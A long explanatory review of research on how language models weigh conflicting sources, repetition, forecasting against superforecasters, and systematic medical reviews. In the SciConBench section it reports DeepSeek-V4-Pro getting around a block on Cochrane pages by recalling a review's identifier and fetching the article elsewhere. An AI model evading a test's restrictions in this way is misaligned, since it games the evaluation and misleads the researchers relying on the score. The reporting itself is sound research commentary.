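In an earlier experiment, described in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with two paragraphs from real web pages, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". They measured how often the models' answers agreed with each paragraph, before and after editing it. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone had no effect or made a paragraph less convincing. Models agreed with a paragraph substantially more often when it had an added opening sentence saying that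 the text was about the question. The models included GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2, all now old. Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance compared with people, but their evidence about people came from earlier studies of how readers judge websites.

Newer models such as GPT-6 Sol and Kimi-K2.6 respond to signs of quality when a prompt states them plainly. But Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the 2024 edits, so their results don't show whether current models still favour a page that echoes the question over one with better references.

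Models also favor some types of source over others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and products. Most of the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Ranking sources this way is a reasonable starting point without other information, but a poor substitute for checking the evidence, since institutions can be wrong and an individual may be the expert.

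### Copies and repetition

Repetition overturned that ranking. When Schuster and colleagues showed the same social media user's table twice, the models' probabilities shifted toward the user's claim by an average of 30 percentage points, and all 13 models preferred it to the government's. Showing identical tables from two different users produced a shift of 34 points. But when both users were listed above a single table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's claim. So the models were responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind a claim. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

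Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat reprints as confirmation. They invented 80 false claims about invented people and asked four models to judge them true or false after reading news reports that supported them:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
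| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure is the share of false claims that a model accepted. A reader who understood the note would accept a claim backed by three copies as often as one backed by a single report. The note had almost no effect on Llama and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and accepted no claims, even true ones, as if the note were a warning that the story was false.

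More recent models can do much better. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on a problem with an exact answer. Two sources each send three yes-or-no reports, each report has a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt gives how dependent the reports from one source are on each other. Three agreeing reports from a source should count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they are copies. Out of 2,976 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 missed the correct probability by more than 0.001 in two, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in one. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three copies as 2.9 independent reports, and an open-weight Gemma model counted them as 5.5.

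Opus and Sol were given the dependence between sources as numbers. When Shao and colleagues described it in words, Opus matched the exact answer in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, although no reader could have worked it out from the description. News articles usually give even less information about dependence, because a newspaper may not mention that it took a story from somewhere else.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. In Shao and colleagues' test, this helped Haiku when the reports were copies. But Opus and Sol followed the instruction even when reports from one source had unrelated errors, so they ignored good evidence. Their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points.

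Another remedy is to remove the copies before the model reads them. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues found that this cut the share of copied lies that models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most about 4 points. But their text-matching program failed completely on copies that a language model had reworded. A second program, which compared names and numbers, caught most of those, but only 17% of the cases in which journalists had reworked the same source.

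Agreement among several models can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a test by Kohli in which nine model judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### How people take advice and count sources

Psychologists often study advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's and letting them revise. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises work by Yaniv and others, which found that people stay too close to their first answer. This is called egocentric discounting. Suppose a man guesses that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, hears a guess of 20,000 and settles on 12,000. If the adviser knows as much as he does and their errors are unrelated, he would do better on average to answer 15,000. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026)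 notes that how far people discount advice depends on what they already know, how unsure they are, how expert the adviser seems and what is at stake.

Zhang and colleagues cite Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), who showed that people also judge an adviser by past performance and adjust how much they rely on later advice. Several models in the table of cues did not make this adjustment.

The open-weight models that Kawada and Kellis tested gave their own prior too little weight, the opposite of the mistake people made in advice experiments. The tasks were too different to show that models in general are more open to advice than people, because the people had already formed an estimate and had to decide whether to give it up.

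People resemble the weaker models more closely in how they respond to repetition. Hearing a statement a second time makes people rate it as more accurate, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) notes that people can also mistake repeated statements from one source for wide agreement. Shao and colleagues connect such mistakes with correlation neglect, the tendency to treat related reports as independent.

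Training and direct comparison both help people recognize when two articles rely on the same source. Journalists who follow the two-source rule count independent sources rather than publications. Two of the researchers on the news-copying study separately compared 100 pairs of articles and agreed every time on whether both articles in a pair came from one source, but ordinary readers rarely have the two articles side by side.

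None of these experiments gave people and models the same conflicting documents, so they cannot show which chooses better. Zhang and colleagues cite a paper that comes closer, by Sun and colleagues (2026). According to its title, people and model judges share shortcuts when they assess trust. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared people and models directly, but as advisers. Participants rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but their donations did not differ between the two.

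### Reporting the disagreement or hiding it

Schuster and colleagues let models decline to choose between their conflicting tables, which gave no good reason to prefer either side, by adding the option "Can't be answered". When no sources were named, eight of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a longer answer hides a disagreement between sources. A language model splits the answer into single claims and judges whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score is the share of claims in conflict. The second is the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, averaged over the claims. Lower is better for both scores.

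For example, suppose a model reads the three phone studies and makes two claims, that bans raise test scores and that suspensions rose at first in a Florida district. Two studies support the first claim and one contradicts it. Only the Florida study addresses the second claim, and it supports it. One of the two claims is contradicted, so the first score is 1/2. The second score is the average share of studies that contradict each claim, here 1/3 and 0, which gives 1/6. If the model had replaced the first claim with a statement that some studies find gains and others almost none, each study would have supported part of it. Liu and colleagues count partial support as support, so both scores would have been zero.

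The method detects conflicts well. On 2,293 test cases, it was right 93% of the time, and when the researchers inspected 50 of its errors, 28 turned out to be mistakes in the test's own labels. They then took 100 of the contentious questions that Wan and colleagues had collected and asked three models for short reports based on the conflicting web pages. These are the shares of claims in conflict:

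| Model | No advice about conflict | Told to be cautious and cover all perspectives | Given detailed rules on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half the claims took a side that one of the supplied documents contradicted, and asking for balance barely changed this. Qwen3-32B did worse with the detailed rules than with no advice. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rules led models to write "A reports X" and "B reports Y" as separate statements, each of which counts as one-sided. If so, the score is part of the problem, because a reader could find such a report balanced.

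A low score is also not always a good sign, because a report could reach zero by leaving out everything controversial. The method treats all documents as equally reliable, so a model can improve its score by hedging a well-established fact that one bad website denies. A parent is better served by a plain answer unless the evidence is mixed, in which case an account of the disagreement is more useful. The score also doesn't measure whether the report's references are accurate.

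Telling a model about specific conflicts between its claims helped more than giving it general advice about using evidence. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and then answer again after seeing which of their claims conflicted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it received only the general advice. Where the method found a conflict, the feedback corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and made 5 of 171 right answers wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose less, from 84.2% to 85.2%.

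One of the correct answers that became wrong after the feedback was about chewing gum in Singapore. A model had answered that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It then changed its answer to say that chewing it is illegal too, because several official-looking documents said so.

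## Collecting evidence, inferring and forecasting under uncertainty

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the evidence and the model only had to judge it. A research agent also has to decide what to look for. After finding the Florida study of phone bans, for example, it could look for a national study, a study of another district or a criticism of the first study. If it chooses poorly, it will have weak evidence however well it reasons afterwards.

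### A game that separates the two skills

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game to measure separately how well players collect evidence and how well they draw conclusions from it. The player has four buttons, A to D, and each press shows red or green. One biased button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the biased button. Only this final answer scores points, so presses are useful only for the information they provide. Each round, the game hides a random selection of buttons, so players often can't press the one they would have chosen.

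In one game of 15 presses, button C showed red five times out of seven, A three times out of four, and B and D each once out of two. Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. That gives C a weight of 1.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.76 and A a weight of 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17, while B and D get 0.36 each. Dividing each weight by the total gives A a probability of 44%, C 29%, and B and D 14% each. A is the best answer even though C showed more reds, because C showed two greens and A showed only one.

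The researchers gave this record to gpt-oss-20b at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much working a model writes before it answers. At low effort, it mentioned only that C had shown red twice and answered C. At high effort, it listed every press, counted the colours and correctly answered A. Its method was still imperfect because it compared the shares of reds, 3/4 against 5/7. That rule would favour a button that showed red on its only press over one that showed red on nine of ten presses, although the second is much more likely to be the biased one.

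### How the researchers split the losses

The best strategy in this game is to press the most probable button available in every round and name the most probable one at the end. Guiomar and colleagues confirmed this with an exact calculation covering all 490,314 possible tallies of reds and greens. This strategy succeeds in 41.7% of games with two presses and 83.4% of games with 15, for an average of 67.8%. It still fails in about a third of games because the presses provide too little evidence.

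To separate skill at collecting evidence from skill at using it, the researchers kept each player's presses and the colours they produced, but replaced the final answer with the most probable button. Sampling loss, the amount lost by collecting poor evidence, is the optimal player's success rate minus the rate after this replacement. Inference loss, the amount lost by misusing the evidence, is the rate after the replacement minus the player's actual rate. The two losses add up to the player's total shortfall from the optimal rate.

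The human baseline came from 50 people who took part in a one-hour competition in person, 46 of whom completed 100 games each. Their individual success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, where guessing would give 25%. Each model played at least 1,400 games in a text version with the same instructions. The first group of models had adjustable reasoning effort, and eight of these played at both low and high effort. A second group wrote up to 500 tokens of working, and a third had to answer with a single token. These are some of the results, with losses in percentage points and the optimal rate rounded to 68%:

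| Player | Success with the best final answer | Actual success | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.5% | 60.8% | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 63.9% | 62.7% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 61.6% | 59.7% | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 60.7% | 45.1% | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, short working | 62.1% | 59.1% | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Average of eight models, high effort | 62.9% | 60.0% | 5.1 | 2.9 |

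The high-effort models succeeded about as often as people, but the models lost most in choosing what to press, while people lost most at the final answer. Six of the eight high-effort models made significantly better inferences than people, and the other two did about as well as people. Every model had a higher sampling loss (the loss from choosing what to press) than people at every level of effort, and the difference was significant in every case except Gemini 2.5 Pro at high effort.

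Raising reasoning effort from low to high cut the average inference loss by 10.9 points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Too little reasoning before each press doesn't explain the difference, because at high effort gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each press and only 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer. The high-effort models usually named the most probable button at the end, but during the game they pressed it less consistently than people did, especially when their first choice was hidden.

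Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a mathematical description to each player's choices. One parameter measures how decisively a player acts on the evidence. At zero, the player ignores the evidence. At one, the player in the example above would name A 44% of the time, matching A's probability. At two, the player would name A 62% of the time, and at very high values, always. This parameter alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss among the models. Another parameter measures whether early or late evidence counts for more. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b relied more heavily on early evidence, whereas later messages carried more weight in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic trials. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b weighted early and late presses almost equally.

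The game is good evidence that a model can be strong at inference and weaker at collecting evidence. It is weaker evidence that people search better than today's research agents, because the models date from 2025 and the researchers tested only one version of the game. The game's best strategy is to keep testing the button that looks most likely, which may suit people's habits. Research often requires the opposite, such as looking for a study that would disprove a favourite conclusion. The models could also waste a round by choosing a hidden button, while the human players' screen prevented this. That difference can't fully explain the result, because the models followed the best strategy less closely than people did even when the researchers counted only valid presses.

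### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting requires collecting evidence from real sources and drawing inferences from it. For example, to estimate the probability that any EU country will restrict data centres by September, a forecaster must find news reports and official statements and reconcile them. The answer is known in September, so the score doesn't depend on the taste of a human or model judge.

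The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 90% instead, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

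However, a forecaster can get a low score without skill. If only 5% of the events in a test happen, someone who answers 5% every time without reading the questions scores 0.0475. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a forecast that uses only the overall frequency of events. Comparing a model with other forecasters on the same questions also guards against this problem.

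### Models and superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, all with yes-or-no answers. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. The market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and many concern one-off events, which take more judgment to forecast.

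In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems probably forecast as well as superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters the results and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. Chance could easily explain the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), and the same was true of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Such a result cannot prove that two forecasters are equally good, and the institute described it as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

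The gap had been closing for some time. The institute's earlier analysis, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 on the Brier score, or about a year of progress, and projected parity for November 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that the superforecasters still led on market questions in April, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. The index runs from 0 to 100, where higher is better and an uninformed guess scores 50. By August, Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6.

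The superforecasters' index on ForecastBench fell by almost five points between April and August, although their forecasts never changed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, attributes the fall to how the benchmark converts scores. It adjusts each market question for difficulty, using the market's error, and then adds back the average difficulty of the whole collection. As harder questions were added, everyone's index fell. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable, although rankings on a single date are still informative.

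### What the market price contributes

Both the superforecasters and the models could see a market price with each market question. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens implies a probability of roughly 36%. The price already combines many people's reading of the evidence, so a forecaster can do well by repeating it. According to the institute's own analysis, which Good Judgment quotes, GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value for 26 of 122 questions, and its answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

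Dominus calculated how much the price was worth. These are the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's best entry | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price (median) | 51.5 |

The benchmark's own models did barely better than a coin toss when they weren't given the market price. Seeing the price improved their forecasts greatly, but they would have done better still by copying it. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's entry and the superforecasters appeared to beat it. Luck alone could produce about two such results among so many entries, but it is a less convincing explanation for these two because other people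 had singled them out before Dominus ran the test. Dominus compared entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate than the price in the question.

The comparison rests on limited human data. The 39 superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects that they faced many questions under severe time pressure and could not work in teams, although teamwork improves their accuracy. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, the company also objected to comparing constantly improving systems with two-year-old human predictions. These objections are reasonable. The July result shows that AI systems probably match what superforecasters did in a hurry in 2024,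 but a well-organised team with time to revise its forecasts could be harder to match. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

### Tournaments with people and AI systems

Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving its professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions in the same season. Depending on the question, the answer is yes or no, a number, or a choice among several options. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. The AI systems had an hour and a half to answer each question, while the professionals had three days and could discuss the questions with one another.

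Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in the summer round. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A lead of 0.26 points is therefore equivalent to giving the outcome 70% when the other team gives it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, equivalent to 70% against 57%.

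The near-tie depends on which AI systems are on the team. A team of all 274 lost by 12 points. When Wilson ranked people and systems individually, professionals took the first four places and six of the first ten, down from nine of the first ten in spring.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. In September 2026, an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* in the Hindustan Times. An AI system from the company Preseen had come third in spring, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen. A single win in a large field depends partly on luck, so the team contest measures the gap better.

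These winners are specialised systems built around language models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them. But a model can improve an existing forecast even if it is less accurate than that forecast. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best single model had a Brier score of 0.095 on 4,974 questions, worse than an outside forecast's score of 0.076. Combining the outside forecast with models' predictions lowered the forecast's error by about 3%, which is possible when the models make different mistakes.

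### Searching, reasoning and questions about policy

A forecasting score reflects both how well a system collects evidence and how well it draws conclusions, but Metaculus has varied each separately in its own test systems. In spring 2026, it ran eight pairs of systems that differed in how much the model reasoned, and the one that reasoned more did better in every pair. Eleven systems that used the same model with different search arrangements had similar scores. These results fit the finding from the button game that extra reasoning mainly improves the use of evidence. The choice of evidence could still matter, because the search services may have found much the same news.

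Companies that build forecasting systems work hard at collecting evidence. The Hindustan Times reports that Mantic, a British startup, supplies its system with specialised data from behind paywalls. Preseen is trying to score commentators' past predictions to decide which commentators to use. Several of the models in Zhang and colleagues' tests ignored this kind of track record. Developers can also have a system forecast a past event using only the information available beforehand, then try again with different instructions. People who already know the outcome can't repeat a forecast in this way.

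Most of these contests test predictions of what will happen, while a parent deciding about phone pouches wants to know what would happen if the school adopted them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers there thought models were improving but still behind the best superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the parent's question. If schools tend to buy pouches when their results are already falling, a forecaster could correctly predict low scores at schools with pouches even if the pouches help.

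## Reviewing scientific and medical literature

Unlike a forecasting question, the question of whether a drug works has no set date when the answer becomes known. Doctors rely instead on systematic reviews, which gather the studies that meet rules written in advance and combine their results. Many of the most respected reviews come from Cochrane, a non-profit organisation with more than 30,000 volunteer clinician authors. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that a review takes 67 weeks on average, and *SciLitBench* (2026) notes that a single high-quality review can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

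### How a systematic review works

Reviewers begin by writing down their question and the rules for which studies to include. The rules usually cover the population, the intervention or exposure, the comparison and the outcome (Xie, Su and colleagues, *MetaSyn*, 2026). A review of phone bans might accept only studies that compare test scores at secondary schools with and without lockable pouches. It would exclude a study of schools where pupils keep their phones in their bags, although a search for "phone bans" would find it.

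The reviewers then search databases such as PubMed, often finding thousands of records, which they screen first by title and abstract and then by reading the full text. They extract the numbers they need from each study they keep and rate its risk of bias, the danger that its design or conduct distorted the result, for example because many patients dropped out. If the studies are similar enough, they pool the results into one estimate, a step called meta-analysis. Finally, they write a conclusion that includes how certain the evidence is. Cochrane reviewers rate this certainty on a scale called GRADE, which runs from high to very low.

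Pooling studies gives more weight to the more precise ones. In this invented example, three trials measure how much a tablet shortens a cold, in days. The standard error is roughly how far chance alone would typically move a trial's result, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Trial | Days saved | Standard error | 95% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
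| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.9 | 4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.6 | 4 |
| Pooled | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.2 to 1.5 | 9 |

Each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so B counts four times as much as A. The pooled estimate is (1 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6) ÷ 9 = 0.83 days, and its standard error is 1 ÷ √9 = 0.33. The pooled result rules out zero effect, but none of the three trials does so alone, so someone who counted significant results would report three failures.

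Counting trials can also make a benefit look better supported than it is. Suppose a much larger fourth trial, with a standard error of 0.2, finds no difference. Its weight is 25, so the pooled estimate falls to 0.22 days, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.6. Three trials still favour the tablet and none favours the placebo, but the evidence for a benefit is now weak.

This calculation assumes that every trial measures the same underlying effect. When patients or doses differ between trials, reviewers often use a version that allows the true effect to vary, which makes the weights more equal. Neither version corrects for bias in badly run trials, so reviewers still have to rate each trial's risk of bias.

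### Screening studies and extracting data

Models do best at the middle stages of this process. The strongest results come from otto-SR, a workflow built on models such as GPT-4.1. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared it with graduate-level researchers:

| Task | Material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping eligible studies (sensitivity) | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
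| Rejecting ineligible studies (specificity) | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting data correctly | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

If a search returned 10,000 records and 100 were eligible, at these rates otto-SR would miss about 3 eligible studies and the researchers would miss 18. Each would also let through about 200 ineligible ones. Missing an eligible study is worse than letting through an ineligible one, because a later reader can discard an irrelevant paper but will never see one that the screener rejected.

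The human figure for screening was measured against the original reviewers' final decisions. If a researcher rejected a study that the original team had accepted on a debatable reading of its own rules, that counted as a miss. The extraction result has a firmer basis because adjudicators checked the original reviews' data without knowing where each answer came from.

The study compared otto-SR's risk-of-bias ratings with adjudicated ratings of 345 studies, but made no new comparison with human performance. Agreement was 0.98 for randomised trials and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests, where 1 is perfect agreement.

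The researchers then used otto-SR to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. The tool found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had included 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the reviews. With the additional data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. An early version of otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* described this as about 12 work-years of reviewing done in two days. According to the revised version, two people checked the output before the final analyses, so the result is evidence for a model working with human checkers. The tool had not been released as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

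Other screening tests gave more varied results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three older models on five reviews. At the title and abstract stage, Llama 3.1 kept 90 to 100% of the eligible studies and cut the number of records people had to read by 62 to 97%. Qwen 2.5 cut the reading further but kept only 77 to 89% of the eligible studies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two Llama models kept 67.5% and 80% of the eligible studies, which the reviewers judged too low to let a model exclude studies alone. It is safer to add the model to the usual team. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 read the same full texts as two human screeners.

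Most of these tests gave the model the rules for which studies to include. Xie and colleagues built a harder test from 422 published meta-analyses and a collection of 140,585 articles. Systems had to find the studies and write their own inclusion criteria, which often differed considerably from the experts' criteria. Systems that found more of the right articles when searching did not always screen better afterwards.

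### Reaching the same conclusion from the same studies

A model can pick the right studies and still misread them. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models screen studies and draft reviews on two liver-disease topics.

Polzak and colleagues tested the final step separately with a benchmark called MedEvidence. They gave models the studies behind a Cochrane finding and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or that there was not enough data. On 284 questions from 100 reviews, DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, matching the reviewers 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60.4% of the time. Models did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, because they tended to pick a definite answer. Asking them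 to grade the quality of each study first did not solve the problem, and models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept studies' findings without enough scepticism. But the comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged which answer each study supported. If it misread every study on a question, that question would be counted as one where no study supported the reviewers' answer.

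The models also had less to read than the reviewers. They saw the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and an abstract for the rest. The question writers, who had one to five years of graduate education, tried to account for this by keeping only questions that the supplied text could answer. No separate group of doctors answered the questions from the same material, so the 62% can't be compared with a human score.

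### Finding the evidence and writing the conclusion

The models in MedEvidence date from 2025 or earlier. A newer benchmark, SciConBench, covers more of the process and includes models from autumn 2026. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) gave research agents the question from a Cochrane review and had them search the web, then write a one-paragraph conclusion. A model then split each conclusion into single facts and compared them with the review.

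The benchmark scores each agent on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. Recall is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the agent also stated. If an agent states 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 1, its precision is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. If it covers 4 of the reviewers' 10 facts, its recall is 0.4. The overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high. In this example, it is 0.43.

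An agent could do well by finding the Cochrane review and copying it. Jung and colleagues therefore ran the test with and without a filter that removed Cochrane pages and anything published after the review. They used 268 reviews that had come out too recently for the models to have seen in training. These are some of the F1 scores:

| System | No search | Search | Search with Cochrane blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
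| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |

With the reviews blocked, the three general models did no better than they had from memory alone, and sometimes worse, so most of Claude's gain from searching came from finding reviews that already contained the answer. Blocking is hard to enforce, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around it by recalling a review's identification number from its training and using it to fetch the article from another database, until the researchers blocked that route too.

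In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven newer models on 185 recent reviews with Cochrane blocked. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 covered the largest share of the reviewers' facts (0.481) but had the lowest precision (0.264). The earlier round used different reviews, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is only a rough measure of progress.

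These scores make the agents look less accurate than they are, because a true statement counts against an agent if the review doesn't mention it. In the earlier round, statements missing from the review were much more common than statements it contradicted. When o3-deep-research wrote with Cochrane blocked, the review supported 45% of its statements, contradicted 6%, and neither supported nor contradicted 49%. But 73% of its conclusions contained at least one contradicted statement.

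The reference labels are also open to dispute. Two doctors who labelled the agents' facts as supported, unsupported or contradicted gave the same label only 69% of the time. In one case, they disagreed about whether a text supported the claim that extra rehabilitation "may provide" benefits after a stroke. One doctor accepted the claim because the text said that higher doses of therapy generally work better, while the other rejected it because the text never discussed adding sessions to usual care. The model judge agreed with each doctor about as often as the doctors agreed with each other.

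There is also no human score for the whole task, because a Cochrane review can take more than two years. Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' conclusions as answers, and those conclusions scored 0.95. This shows that the scoring works, but a second team of experts starting from scratch would probably score lower.

Some of the errors would matter to a patient. On surgery for one type of brain haemorrhage, o3-deep-research reported no significant improvement in survival or recovery, while the Cochrane review found that surgery may improve both. Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet prevents heart disease, but the reviewers had rated that evidence low to very low. Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 runs. They found mistakes in combining the evidence in 18 runs, such as overstated certainty or invented statistics, and mistakes in finding or choosing it in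 6. In the button game described earlier, models with plenty of reasoning lost more from collecting poor evidence than from misusing it. Judging from the logs, misusing evidence seems to be the bigger problem in medical reviews, where an agent has to keep track of many outcomes and how certain each one is.

Products that people use also made these errors, even though they could access Cochrane's pages. Google's AI Overview scored 0.384 and contradicted the review at least once in 56% of its answers. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522 and did so in 51%.

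### Answers that experts prefer

Even so, experts can be happy with model-written answers. The claim that models had overtaken people at this work dates back to at least 2024, when a paper on a system called PaperQA2 was titled *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. In part of that study, people judged whether passages from the literature contradicted a claim. They were told to compare the two texts without evaluating either for truth or quality, so this part left out the judgment of quality that a systematic review depends on.

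OpenScholar, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, searches 45 million open-access papers, writes an answer with references and then revises its own draft. *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (Nature, 2026) reports that experts preferred its answers to ones written by other experts 51% of the time when it used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o's answers without OpenScholar only 32% of the time. UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar* reports that there were 16 judges, all with PhD-level expertise, and the expert writers had PhDs too.

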